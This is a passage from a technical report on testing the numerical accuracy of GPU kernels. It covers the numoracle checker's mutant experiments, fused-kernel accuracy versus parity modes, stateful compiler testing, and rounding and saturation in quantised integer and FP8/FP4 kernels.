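numoracle therefore calibrates itself on each new GPU or compiler version, which takes less than a minute. It evaluates each mathematical function on about four million inputs and fits a truncation model to the tensor cores. The fit gave steps of 16 products on the RTX PRO 6000 and 8 on the A100, in agreement with Khattak and Mikaitis. But an early version of the truncation model was too optimistic. Shi added one large product to many tiny ones on the A100, and the error was up to 1.97 times what the model allowed. The present,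 more generous allowance covered all 240 configurations of that test.

If a GPU is less accurate than assumed in A2, numoracle raises false alarms, which a developer will notice. An output that passes is within B of the exact value even if A1 and A2 are false, because the check measures the output's error directly and relies only on the fp64 arithmetic. Shi compared that arithmetic with 100-digit calculations for 40 outputs on 20 inputs each, and the differences were far inside the margin. However, an allowance that is too generous makes B large and a pass uninformative.

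The precision plan carries the same risk, since numoracle cannot check whether the tester described the kernel correctly. One of Shi's plans wrongly listed a bf16 product as fp32, which caused false alarms until Shi corrected it. The opposite mistake would have weakened the test without any visible sign.

### Results on 13 kernels

Shi tried numoracle on 13 kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Eleven came from Liger-Kernel and Unsloth, another library for training language models, and covered normalisation, activation functions, position encodings and the cross-entropy loss. The other two were vLLM's Mamba2 kernels. Each ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32, with matrices of four shapes, on an RTX PRO 6000 and an A100.

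On each GPU, numoracle raised no false alarms in 3,960 runs of the correct kernels and 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as kernels with other block sizes or a different order of addition. This fits the theory but cannot confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Even if all 33,960 runs were independent, which they are not, they would show only that the rate is below about one in 11,000.

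To measure how many faults numoracle catches, Shi made mutants, which are copies of a correct kernel with one deliberate fault each. The faults include truncating a result instead of rounding it, adding an extra rounding, and shifting by one the mask that marks the end of a row. After Shi excluded those that crashed or never changed an output, 124 remained. A test catches a mutant if it rejects the mutant and accepts the correct kernel on the same input. On the RTX PRO 6000 the results were:

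| Test | Correct runs rejected | Mutants caught (of 124) |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 116 |
| Formula based on format and sum length | 18% | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 8% | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 6% | 76 |
| PyTorch defaults | 34% | 59 |

The formula in the second row was proposed for AMD's library aiter to replace a fixed atol of 100. It bases the tolerance on the largest of three quantities: the unit roundoff of the format the kernel computes in, the unit roundoff of the output format, and the accumulator's unit roundoff multiplied by the length of the sum. The libraries' own tests do not cover every format, and on the inputs they do cover, numoracle caught 106 mutants. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written kernels, uses the setting in the fourth row for 16-bit formats. PyTorch's defaults do worst on both counts because they rejected every run of the correct vLLM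 kernels, which left no input on which they could catch a vLLM mutant. The clearest difference is on truncating mutants in Liger, where numoracle caught all 11 and no other test caught more than 3.

Shi designed the method and chose the mutants, and deliberate faults may not resemble those that developers make. Because a careful developer would tune fixed tolerances, Shi tuned 400 configurations of them, with separate tolerances for each operator or each output, PyTorch or fp64 references, and safety factors from 1 to 16. For the Liger kernels, no configuration with at most 1 per cent false alarms on every group of inputs caught more than 31 of the 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50. The configurations that caught 50 rejected at least 12 per cent of correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35 per cent on rows close to ε.

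A fixed tolerance can match numoracle on inputs that the developer already has. Shi picked the best tolerance for each kernel in hindsight, using the test inputs and the mutants themselves, and it caught 52 of the 53 Liger mutants without a false alarm. The same tolerance rejected 70 per cent of correct runs on rows close to ε. The advantage of numoracle is also less certain for the other libraries. With at most 1 per cent false alarms, tuned tolerances caught 22 of 27 Unsloth mutants against numoracle's 25, and 36 of 44 vLLM mutants against 41. Differences of that size could be chance.

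An easier alternative, which needs no analysis of the kernel, is to learn the tolerance from correct runs. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, takes the 95th percentile of the errors in such runs and multiplies it by 1.5, so that a single extreme case cannot set the tolerance. When Shi calibrated this rule on one set of inputs and applied it to later ones, it rejected between 31 and 41 per cent of correct runs, depending on the library, and at least 90 per cent on rows close to ε. The rule works only if future inputs resemble the calibration inputs.

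numoracle has trouble with unfamiliar inputs too, but reports it differently. Shi ran the kernels on four new families of inputs, including numbers spread over six orders of magnitude and rows with a large common offset. Tuned tolerances rejected about 30 per cent of correct runs on those two families. numoracle rejected none, but 634 of the 17,016 runs on each GPU, or 3.7 per cent, were inconclusive. All of them were fp16 activation kernels with outputs near 65,504, the largest fp16 number. The error bound reached past that limit, so numoracle could not rule out an overflow and A3 failed. A tighter bound on the curvature of the activation function might settle many of these cases.

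An inconclusive result certifies nothing, and a developer still has to decide whether it should block a release. This also limits how strict the guarantee can be, because none of the 3,600 main test cases qualifies for a verdict if the tester asks for a δ of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶. The checks typically take about 80 times as long as the kernels, but that is still only a few hundredths of a second per call.

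### The limit of a single run

numoracle missed eight mutants, and a smaller tolerance would not have caught all of them safely. The precision plan allows a set of legal outputs for each input. If a faulty kernel happens to produce one of these outputs, a correct kernel could have produced it too, so any test that accepts every correct kernel must accept the faulty one on that input. Shi calls this the single-run limit.

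Misplacing ε in RMSNorm is a typical case. If the mean square of a row is around 1, the fault changes the output by about one part in a million, far less than one bf16 rounding, and numoracle missed all three mutants of this kind on the main inputs. If the mean square is close to ε, the same fault changes the output greatly, and numoracle caught it every time.

Comparing more of the output can also help. The cross-entropy kernels normally return the mean loss over all rows, and averaging hid the fault in two of the Liger mutants. numoracle detected both faults when the kernel returned the loss for each row.

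Some of the eight misses are arguably not accuracy faults. For example, one Unsloth mutant was closer to the exact answer than the correct kernel was. Others expose a weakness of numoracle, whose allowances for the GPU's mathematical functions are large compared with fp32 rounding errors. It detected Liger mutants in 85 per cent of bf16 runs but only 43 per cent of fp32 runs. Its acceptance region also differs from the legal set, so Shi does not claim that every missed fault would escape every possible test.

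A test that pools many runs could help reveal a fault that repeats, but it would need a preset limit on bias, because the errors of correct kernels do not always average out. Two of the missed vLLM mutants truncate their results, and their outputs were biased towards zero in 95 to 97 per cent of runs. The outputs of correct normalisation kernels were biased in the same direction in 56 to 64 per cent of runs, and Unsloth's correct position-encoding gradient deviated in the same direction every time. Shi leaves setting such a limit to future work.

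## Fused kernels

The normalisation kernels in Shi's experiments are fused kernels. Engineers fuse operations mainly because moving data is slow. In a language model, a matrix product often comes just before an activation function. If separate kernels run the two operations, the first writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the second loads it again. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* describes the activation as requiring little computation and attributes the bottleneck to the extra kernel launch and the memory traffic. A fused kernel applies the activation while the product is still in registers, the small memories inside the arithmetic units.

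Fusion also saves the memory that intermediate results would take up, as bit-ml's *fused swiglu kernel* notes. The last matrix product in a language model gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, at every position in the text. In an example from PyTorch's *Peak Performance Minimized Memory*, the logits for a training step on 8 texts of 4,096 positions, with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, take 16.8 GB. Liger's fused cross-entropy kernel computes the product and the loss for one chunk of positions at a time, so it never stores all the logits at once.

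### Roundings that disappear or move

Separate kernels round each intermediate result to its storage format, while a fused kernel can keep the same results in fp32. The table follows RMSNorm on a row whose entries are all 1.484375, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a weight of 1.5. The exact answer is 1.5 to six digits. The fused column uses the same precision at each step as Liger's kernel.

| Step | Separate kernels | Fused kernel |
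|---|---|---|
| Square each entry | 2.203125 (bf16) | 2.203369 (fp32) |
| Average the squares | 2.203125 (bf16) | 2.203369 (fp32) |
| Add ε | 2.203125 (bf16) | 2.203370 (fp32) |
| Take the reciprocal square root | 0.671875 (bf16) | 0.673684 (fp32) |
| Multiply the row by it | 0.99609375 (bf16) | 1 (bf16) |
| Multiply by the weight | 1.4921875 (bf16) | 1.5 (bf16) |

The separate kernels round to bf16 six times and the fused kernel twice. ε is too small to change a bf16 number near 2, so adding it has no effect in the left column. Most of the error comes from rounding the reciprocal square root, which falls almost halfway between two bf16 numbers. The final result is one bf16 step too low.

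The fused kernel could drop one more rounding by keeping the normalised row in fp32 until it has applied the weight. Liger keeps that rounding in its "llama" setting, which follows the Llama code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a collection of standard implementations of many open models. So where a kernel rounds can be a design choice as well as a side effect of storage.

Other fused kernels remove roundings in the same way. The AI software company Modular has a kernel that combines a matrix product with SwiGLU, an activation that multiplies one half of the product by a function of the other half. *fused_swiglu* states that the kernel computes the activation in fp32 registers and writes only the result in bf16.

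Rounding can also move to where it does not affect the main output. Liger's LayerNorm kernel saves each row's mean and a scale factor for the kernel that later computes the gradients. Until September 2026 it saved them in the input format, which rounded them when the input was bf16 or fp16. The rounding affected the gradients but not the normalised row, which the kernel computed from the more precise values.

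### What a tester can still compare

A test of a fused kernel can use only the kernel's inputs and outputs. The BLAS test programs and the accuracy grades require access to the matrix product, so they do not apply to one computed inside a fused kernel. A good result for cuBLAS is also not evidence about a fused kernel with its own multiplication code.

The reference has to cover the whole fused operation, and testers usually build it from separate operations. These may not fit together directly. Modular's kernel, for example, requires the caller to rearrange the weight matrix so that the two halves of each activation are in neighbouring columns, and a composed reference has to use the same arrangement. Where no suitable reference existed, Vu and Tan had an AI agent draft a simple one under their direction. Shi's reference programs for the Liger kernels are 10 to 29 lines long, but the one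 for vLLM's Mamba2 kernel is 145 lines, including helper code for tiling, number formats and passing the state along.

The reference can also need too much memory. In PyTorch's example, storing all its logits in fp64 would take about 67 GB, so testers have to use smaller problems or process the reference in chunks too. Chunking doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, because each position has its own loss, but it adds code in which the reference and the kernel could make the same mistake.

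Later steps in a kernel can hide an earlier error. Suppose a faulty copy of the fused RMSNorm kernel rounds the reciprocal square root to bf16. On the row in the table, it returns 1.4921875 instead of 1.5. On a row whose entries are all 1.5625, the reciprocal square root is 0.64 and the fault changes it to 0.640625. The normalised entry becomes 1.00098 instead of 1, but the next rounding to bf16 gives exactly 1, so the output is correct in every bit.

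Averaging also hides errors, as it did in two of Shi's cross-entropy mutants. Even when the kernel returned the loss for each row, the fixed tolerances rejected neither mutant in any of 240 runs, while numoracle rejected one in 138 runs and the other in 157.

Some errors inside a fused kernel cancel on every input. For example, cross-entropy depends only on the differences between the logits at a position, so a fused kernel that added the same amount to all of them would still compute the right function. Testing can miss a harmful error if it cancels on the test inputs but not on others.

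Kernel writers can restore some of the lost detail by adding outputs. The documentation of *fused linear ce*, a kernel for the same product and loss, notes that a switch to a fused loss normally removes the accuracy and entropy figures, because no logits are left to compute them from. That kernel can return both from the same pass over the vocabulary. Entropy depends on all the logits at a position, so it would also give a tester a second number to compare.

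Testers can sometimes choose inputs that make the effect of the later steps exactly predictable. SwiGLU multiplies each gate value g by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which rounds to 1 in fp32 once g is above about 17. If the matrices hold whole numbers and every gate is larger than that, an accurate kernel should return the product of two whole numbers, rounded once at the end. The exact comparison used for GEMM then also works on the fused kernel, but only for gates in this range.

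### Accuracy mode and parity mode

The fused and separate versions of RMSNorm in the table disagree, so a tester has to decide which one is the standard. Shi distinguishes two modes. In accuracy mode, the reference is the intended mathematics, and the kernel passes if its error is no larger than its precision plan allows. In parity mode, the reference also includes selected rounding steps from a trusted implementation, such as a conversion to bf16 halfway through. The kernel may still add its terms in any order, so parity is weaker than bit-exactness.

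Several repairs to Liger-Kernel show how the modes differ. Shi ran the code from before and after each repair on the same inputs and counted an input as a detection if the test rejected the old version and accepted the new one. In accuracy mode, numoracle never rejected a repaired version.

| Repair | What the old version did | Detected by numoracle | Detected by the project's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
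| #92, RMSNorm | Lacked fp32 conversions that the reference has | 149 of 160 | 0 of 80 |
| #1329, cross-entropy | Stored a value in low precision too early | 49 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| #1498, LayerNorm | Saved the mean and scale in the input format | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| #1433, matrix product and divergence loss | Kept the product in the input format | 128 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| #986, GEGLU | Skipped a conversion that Hugging Face makes | 0 of 80 | Not replayed |

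GEGLU is a gated activation similar to SwiGLU. Before repair #986, Liger's kernel was more accurate than the Hugging Face version because it did not round one intermediate value to the short format. The repair, merged in December 2025, added that rounding. Both versions pass in accuracy mode, but a fixed tolerance that Shi had tuned against PyTorch's low-precision result distinguished them on 74 of 80 inputs, because it measured the distance from that less accurate result.

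numoracle could not separate the two GEGLU versions in parity mode either. Suppose the exact value before the conversion is 1.0039. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1 and 1.0078125, and their midpoint is 1.00390625, so the reference rounds down to 1. A correct kernel with a tiny earlier error might have 1.00391 and round up. The test has to accept both neighbours, and a kernel that skips the conversion has a value between them. numoracle allows a full step of this kind for every element, including the many that lie far from a midpoint, where all correct kernels round to the same number. A sharper rule might tell the versions apart there.

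Repair #1433 went in the opposite direction. The kernel multiplies by the model's output matrix and then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Developers use it to train a small model to imitate a larger one. The old version kept the logits in the input format. A bf16 logit between 16 and 32 can be off by up to 0.0625, which changes its exponential by about 6 per cent. In fp16, the change over the same range is at most 0.8 per cent. This fits the results, in which numoracle detected the fault on 114 of 120 bf16 inputs but only 14 of 80 fp16 inputs, all 14 with large logits.

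The project's earlier test did not detect the fault in #1433 on any input, and it rejected the repaired kernel on 40 of 120 inputs. It probably missed the fault because a PyTorch reference composed of bf16 operations also stores the logits in bf16, and so shared the fault. A tolerance that Shi tuned against PyTorch on separate inputs detected the fault once and rejected the repaired kernel 101 times. numoracle's result depends on the hardware. On the A100 it detected the fault on only 86 inputs, because that GPU truncates more often and so needs a wider error bound. Shi assumed that cuBLAS, which computes the product in this kernel, truncates in the same way as the units measured through Triton.

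### The standard for a model that is already trained

A model trained with the reference's roundings has weights that suit those roundings, and its developers evaluated it with them, which favours parity. Many users also expect parity. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to replace the library's layers with Liger's kernels through a single setting, and LinkedIn's *Liger Kernel* advertises a speed gain from one line of code. Someone who changes one line for speed would probably be surprised to get a slightly different model.

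The case for accuracy is that the reference's roundings often depend on an arbitrary division of the work into kernels. PyTorch's results may also change between releases, while the exact function stays the same. Two kernels that are each close to the exact function are also close to each other, which helps when one program trains a model and another serves it.

*The Three Horsemen of Numerical Divergence in Hybrid Models*, a forum post from 2026, gives some evidence on this mismatch for one model, OLMo Hybrid 7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. At 1,000 tokens, using fp32 in the recurrent layers and the output layer removed about 40 per cent of the divergence between training and inference that remained with bf16. In preliminary results, matching the precision of the recurrent layers between the two ways of running the model also appeared to cut the divergence by 26.6 per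 cent. Both higher accuracy and closer matching seem to help, but results from one model are not enough to show which matters more.

For a finished model, parity is the better default because the evidence about the model's behaviour comes from the version with those roundings. The specification should then include the roundings, much as exact replication in the draft aviation standard requires a model description that fixes them. For a new training run, accuracy is the better default, provided that the serving kernels follow the same rule. A certificate should state which mode was used, because the old GEGLU kernel passes in one mode and should fail in the other.

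### Kernels that a compiler fuses

Engineers write Liger's fused kernels by hand, but AI compilers such as PyTorch's torch.compile fuse operations automatically. Developers usually test these compilers by running a model with and without compilation and comparing the results. As with the C compilers McKeeman tested, a disagreement does not show which result is wrong.

Compilers add a further difficulty because they keep compiled code for later calls. Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, studied 26 public bug reports in which an earlier call made a later one go wrong. In one PyTorch case, a user compiled a function that adds two numbers, and it correctly returned 9 for 6 and 3. The user then gave the same numbers to a second function, which had the same code structure but multiplied them. PyTorch reused the first function's compiled code and returned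 9 instead of 18. In another case, a compiled model went on using its old weights after the user had loaded new ones. A test that makes each call in a fresh process cannot find such faults.

Their program, Rondo, therefore generates sequences of calls and runs each sequence in three ways: without compilation, with compilation but clearing the compiler's memory before every call, and with compilation while keeping that memory between calls. If only the third run gives a wrong result, the compiler's memory is the likely cause. Rondo confirms this by repeating the failing call from the same program state, once with the compiler's memory and once without it.

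Ge and colleagues then measured how much each kind of check contributes, using 50,074 labelled test cases. Each row of the table also includes the checks from the rows above it.

| Checks | Faulty test cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 31 | 0 |
| Numbers, compiled against uncompiled | 354 | 3 |
| Numbers, also with the compiler's memory cleared | 382 | 3 |
| Shapes, formats, special values and program state | 487 | 3 |
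| Mathematical properties | 539 | 4 |

The usual comparison of compiled and uncompiled numbers missed 185 of the 539 test cases, about a third. The last level can also find errors that all three runs share, for instance by testing whether results satisfy known identities and bounds, or whether one implementation disagrees with at least two others. Many test cases can come from the same bug. Across PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore, the team found 117 distinct bugs, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. Developers had confirmed 35 of the 39 bugs the team reported.

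Only four of 543 alarms were false, but the comparison uses fixed tolerances for each number format. It also reports a disagreement when one implementation returns zero and the other does not, although a correct kernel may return either when large terms cancel. Such cases were evidently rare in the 24 model architectures tested, but they may be more common where fusion changes the order of long sums.

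A low false-alarm rate does not show how many faults remain. In the coverage experiment, which stopped after 600 test cases, Rondo ran about 15 per cent of the Python lines in PyTorch's compiler, slightly more than any of the four other methods. A certificate for a compiled kernel must also identify the compiled code it covers, because the same model and inputs can compile to different code depending on what the program ran earlier.

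## Quantised kernels

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and often the numbers that pass between its layers, as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers with shared scale factors. Comparing a kernel with a reference tests whether the kernel computes the quantised operation as its specification defines it. Developers often confuse this with testing how far the quantised operation is from the original one, which the comparison can't measure because both programs start from the same low-bit numbers. If someone chose the scale factors badly, a kernel can match its reference in every bit while the model gives poor answers.

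The distinction matches Shi's two modes for fused kernels. Rounding to a low-bit format can be part of the specification in parity mode, but in accuracy mode it counts as an error relative to the unquantised input. Someone testing a quantised kernel usually wants parity.

### The integer scheme

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for running models on phones and other small devices. In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, each integer q stands for a real number:

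real value = scale × (q − zero point)

The zero point is the integer that represents the real number 0. Activations, the numbers that pass between layers, use integers from −128 to 127 and may have any zero point in that range. Weights use −127 to 127, and their zero point is always 0. In a convolution, each output channel can have its own weight scale.

To multiply a row of inputs a by a column of weights b, a kernel adds up integer products in a 32-bit accumulator:

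acc = Σ (qₐ − zₐ)·q_b = Σ qₐ·q_b − zₐ·Σ q_b

Here zₐ is the zero point of the inputs. The last sum depends only on the weights, so a fast kernel computes it once in advance. Google requires the zero point of the weights to be zero, because any other value would add a term that has to be recomputed for every input.

The accumulator's scale is the input scale times the weight scale, which generally differs from the output's scale. The kernel therefore multiplies the accumulator by

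M = (input scale × weight scale) / output scale

It then rounds to an integer, adds the output's zero point and limits the result to the 8-bit range. Engineers call this step rescaling or requantisation.

Suppose the input scale is 0.125, the weight scale 0.0625 and the output scale 0.25, so the rescaling factor M is 1/32. The inputs are 30 and 62 with a zero point of −10, which represent 5 and 9. The weights are 14 and 4, which represent 0.875 and 0.25. The accumulator is 40 × 14 + 72 × 4 = 848, which represents 6.625, the exact answer. Rescaling gives 848/32 = 26.5, so with an output zero point of 0 the kernel must return either 26, which represents 6.5, or 27, which represents 6.75. Both are 0.125 away from the exact answer, so they approximate the original operation equally well, but only one is correct if the specification fixes a rule for ties.

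### Why the sum can be exact

If nothing overflows, a kernel computes the same accumulator value in whatever order it adds the integers. An input minus its zero point is at most 255 in size and a weight at most 127, so each product is at most 32,385. A 32-bit accumulator can therefore hold any sum of up to 66,311 products.

Integer additions that wrap around on overflow, as ordinary integer instructions do, give the same total in any order. With saturating instructions, the order can change the total, because they replace a result that is too large with the largest number in the format. With a 16-bit limit of 32,767, (30,000 + 10,000) − 20,000 gives 12,767, while 30,000 + (10,000 − 20,000) gives 20,000.

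If the specification also fixes the rescaling, each input has only one correct output, so the tester needs no tolerance and any difference from a correct reference is a fault in the kernel. TOSA's exact-match rule for integer operators relies on this.

The small number formats also allow some exhaustive tests. For given scales, an 8-bit activation function such as tanh has only 256 possible inputs, and an addition of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536. For each multiplier, the rescaling step has about 4.3 billion possible accumulators, which a tester can still enumerate. A whole matrix product has far too many possible inputs to enumerate, but a tester can check the sum and the rescaling separately if the kernel makes the accumulator available. Google's matrix library ruy returns the raw accumulators when the caller requests a 32-bit result.

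Comparing the accumulators helps because rescaling hides small errors. With a multiplier of 1/32, 32 consecutive accumulator values give the same output. A kernel whose accumulator is always off by 1 therefore returns a wrong output for only about one element in 32, and fewer if many results fall outside the 8-bit range.

### Rounding after the sum

The example's tie has several possible results, depending on the rule:

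| Rule for ties | 26.5 becomes | −26.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 27 | −26 |
| Away from zero | 27 | −27 |
| To the even neighbour | 26 | −26 |

All three rules for rounding ties are in use. Palangpour (2017), in *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp*, noticed that TensorFlow appeared to round ties upwards, while gemmlowp, Google's low-precision matrix library, rounded them away from zero. Floating-point arithmetic normally rounds ties to even.

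A kernel that rounds twice causes disagreements more often. A typical multiplier is not a power of two, so the kernel stores it as a 32-bit integer and a shift. The older method rounds once after the multiplication and again after the shift. For M = 1/32, the integer represents one half and the shift divides by 16. An accumulator of 847 becomes 423.5, which rounds to 424. Dividing by 16 then gives 26.5, which rounds to 27. The exact quotient is 26.47, so a kernel that rounds only once returns 26. With this multiplier, double rounding gives the wrong result for one positive accumulator in 32.

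TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels have used double rounding. *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization*, a GitHub proposal by veblush, puts the resulting off-by-one errors at about 1.8 per cent of outputs. The optimised kernels for phones and desktop computers round once, so in this case the reference is less accurate than the kernels that developers might test against it. Google's developers added single rounding in 2021 but left it off by default because they feared regressions. TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers (TFLM), the version for very small devices, kept double rounding in its reference kernels. A developer can therefore check a model with single rounding on a desktop computer and then deploy it on a device that rounds twice, which veblush calls a "Validation Trap".

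Arm's kernels for its small Cortex-M processors match TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels bit for bit, according to Arm's *CMSIS NN*. Where TensorFlow Lite's microcontroller reference kernels differ from its standard ones, Arm's kernels follow the microcontroller ones. Every operator has a plain C version, and most also have versions for processors with vector instructions. Arm's *Unit tests for CMSIS-NN* lists which reference kernels each operator matches. Convolution, fully connected layers, softmax, pooling, addition and multiplication match both sets, while the LSTM, a recurrent layer, and SVDF, a layer for streaming audio and similar data, match only the microcontroller set. For most tests, Arm builds a small model, runs it through a TensorFlow interpreter to get the expected integers, and stores them to compare with the kernel's output on a real or simulated processor.

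Whether CMSIS-NN matches TensorFlow Lite bit for bit also depends on how both are set to round. CMSIS-NN has a compile-time option for single rounding, which Arm says may affect the output and which needs the equivalent option in TensorFlow Lite. *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a forum post, describes a script that finds inputs on which single and double rounding give different results, then checks which result the reference interpreter returns. In these tests of TensorFlow 2.21.0, convolution, fully connected layers and averages rounded once, while addition, subtraction, multiplication and depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, rounded twice. CMSIS-NN's single global option cannot reproduce that mixture. A claim of bit-exactness therefore has to name the version of the reference, the operator and the rounding option.

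In an early 2021 comment in the source code of Google's ruy library, the developers warn that their reference code for rescaling is not meant as a bit-exact standard. Single rounding was more accurate and faster on Cortex-M processors, but slower on x86 and larger Arm processors. Some AI accelerators are better suited to rescaling in fp32, others to fp16, bf16 or 16-bit integers, and the developers saw no hope of one method that is efficient on all of them. oneDNN, a kernel library that Intel started, applies its scales in fp32, according to documentation from the UXL Foundation, which now hosts it. Google accordingly accepts LiteRT implementations that are not bit-exact and promises test suites with a tolerance for each operation.

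A tolerance of 1 in the last place accepts all of these rounding methods, but it also accepts real faults. A kernel that truncates instead of rounding is never off by more than 1, but it is wrong on about half its outputs. With a multiplier of 1/32, a kernel that drops a product of 32 or less also stays within the tolerance. Exact comparison detects such faults quickly. If each output independently has a 1.8 per cent chance of differing, comparing 100 outputs finds a difference about 84 per cent of the time, and comparing 1,000 almost always does.

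### Saturation on older x86 processors

Some x86 kernels get the sum itself wrong. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* explains the problem for processors with the AVX2 or AVX-512 vector instructions but without the later DL Boost extension. Their fastest method uses an instruction that multiplies unsigned 8-bit numbers by signed ones, adds neighbouring products in pairs and stores each sum in 16 bits. If the unsigned numbers are both 255 and the signed ones both 127, the pair adds up to

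255 × 127 + 255 × 127 = 64,770

The instruction returns 32,767 because that is the largest signed 16-bit number. Later additions use 32 bits but cannot recover the amount lost in the first addition.

The error can be worse when both inputs are signed. The instruction needs one unsigned input, so oneDNN adds 128 to every number in the first input and afterwards subtracts 128 times the sum of the weights. If two input values and their two weights are all 127, the correct answer is 32,258, but the kernel computes 32,767 − 128 × 254 = 255.

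DL Boost processors, starting with the Cascade Lake server generation, have an instruction that adds four products in 32 bits and is always exact. Older processors can get an exact result with a sequence of instructions that runs at half the speed. oneDNN's matrix product therefore leaves the caller to avoid saturation, for instance by keeping the signed weights between −64 and 63. Its convolution for signed inputs halves the weights in advance and scales the result back, which avoids saturation but adds a rounding error.

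ONNX Runtime, which runs models in the ONNX format, also offers a correction, but it is off by default. *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix* added this option, which switches to a different multiplication on older processors when some weight lies outside −64 to 63. More recently, developers saw accuracy fall on some models on AVX2 processors. ONNX Runtime's *Add CMake option to enable saturation checker for ConvSymKernelAvx2* adds a debugging check that repeats each risky addition in 32 bits and warns if the result would not fit in 16 bits.

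Whether a test finds the fault depends on both the data and the machine. If both inputs are uniformly random over their full ranges, roughly one pair in thirty saturates, so an exact comparison on an older processor finds the fault almost at once. Weights in real models cluster near 0, so a test that uses them may rarely trigger it. On a newer processor, the same library chooses the exact instruction, so no test there can find the fault. For a single kernel, comparison with a plain 32-bit reference on the older machine exposes the fault directly. The claim in OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, a page its developers have since marked as deprecated, is therefore too strong for a single kernel. The page describes running the model on both kinds of processor as the only way to detect saturation, with an accuracy difference of more than 1 per cent as the main sign.

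A developer who knows the weights can rule out overflow in the kernel's 16-bit sums of paired products for every input without running the kernel. The unsigned inputs are at most 255, and 255 × 128 = 32,640 fits in a signed 16-bit integer, but 255 × 129 does not. A pair of weights is therefore safe for all inputs exactly when its positive weights add up to at most 128 and its negative weights to at least −128. Checking every pair takes one pass over the weights, but the developer has to know which weights the kernel pairs. Keeping all weights between −64 and 63 is stricter than necessary, but it works for any pairing.

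### Low-bit floating point

Language models increasingly use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which make the sum subject to rounding again. The two FP8 formats are E4M3, with four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a maximum of 448, and E5M2, with five exponent bits, two fraction bits and a maximum of 57,344. The 4-bit format, E2M1, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

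Such short numbers need a shared scale. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat et al., 2023), written for a group of companies that includes AMD, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defines a family of formats. In MXFP4, each block of 32 E2M1 numbers shares a power-of-two scale. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, with an E4M3 scale for each block and an fp32 scale for the whole matrix. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 4.5.

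The sum within a block can still be exact. Every product of two E2M1 numbers is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36, so 32 of them add up to at most 1,152, or 4,608 steps of 0.25. That fits in 13 bits, so a kernel can add the products in any order without rounding. For NVFP4, the block sum takes at most 12 bits and the product of two E4M3 scales at most 8, so fp32 can also hold the scaled result exactly.

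Rounding errors occur again when the kernel adds blocks whose sums differ greatly in size. The result then depends on the order of the blocks, and the tester needs the classical error bound. If the sums within blocks are exact, the bound needs to count only the additions between blocks. For 4,096 products in MXFP4 that is 128 additions, which makes the bound about a thirtieth as large as if it counted all 4,096. Exact sums are harder in FP8, because the nonzero products of E4M3 numbers range in magnitude from 2⁻¹⁸ to about 200,000, so an exact sum needs more than 35 bits.

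A tester cannot assume that a kernel adds exactly, even within a block. The H100's FP8 unit, for example, has 13 fraction bits. The MX specification by Rouhani and colleagues leaves the sum's internal precision and order of operations to the implementer. It recommends but does not require an fp32 result for long sums, and it sets no error limit. Two kernels can both comply and still differ considerably, so compliance is no substitute for an error bound.

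Converting ordinary numbers to a low-bit format is easier to specify exactly, but the result still depends on the rounding rule and the method for choosing the scale. The MX specification requires support for rounding ties to even and allows other rules. It gives a basic method for choosing the scale but leaves detailed methods out of scope. NVFP4's block scale is the largest number divided by 6, rounded to E4M3.

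| Method | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, scale 2, ties to even | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| MXFP4, scale 2, ties away from zero | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| NVFP4, scale 1.625 | 3.25 | 4.875 | 6.5 | 9.75 |

The tie rule alone decides whether 10 becomes 8 or 12, because 10 divided by the scale is 5, halfway between 4 and 6. Values near a tie cause trouble when a kernel computes its own inputs before converting them. One correct kernel may compute 4.9999 and another 5.0001, which convert to 4 and 6, so the second result is 50% larger than the first. A test of the combined operation has to accept both, as Shi's parity mode does for a conversion to bf16, but the gap here is far wider than in bf16.

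It is therefore better to test the conversion and the multiplication separately. Once the specification fixes the scale and the tie rule, the conversion has one right answer for each input, so a plain reference can check it. vLLM includes one for NVFP4, `ref_nvfp4_quant`. The tester can then give the multiplication kernel ready-made quantised blocks and compare its sum with an fp64 reference, using a bound such as numoracle's. Treating the conversion as another rounding error would make the bound nearly useless, because the unit roundoff of E2M1 is one quarter and the classical bound no longer holds once a sum has four terms.

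Rounding also occurs when a kernel converts integers back to floating point. One ONNX Runtime kernel does this in fp16 and first rounds the product of the scale and the zero point. Suppose the scale is 1.1, which fp16 stores as about 1.0996, and the zero point is 130. The product is about 142.95, but fp16 numbers near it are 0.125 apart, so the kernel stores 143. When it then converts the integer 130, which represents exactly 0, it returns about −0.05. The test's reference used fp32 and differed from the kernel by up to 0.15. ONNX Runtime's *Fix NeonFp16DequantB8Bit reference to match kernel fp16 precision* removed the disagreement by adding the kernel's rounding to the reference. This is legitimate if the developers accept the fp16 step as part of the precision plan, but the test no longer measures how much accuracy that step loses.

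### Distance from the original model

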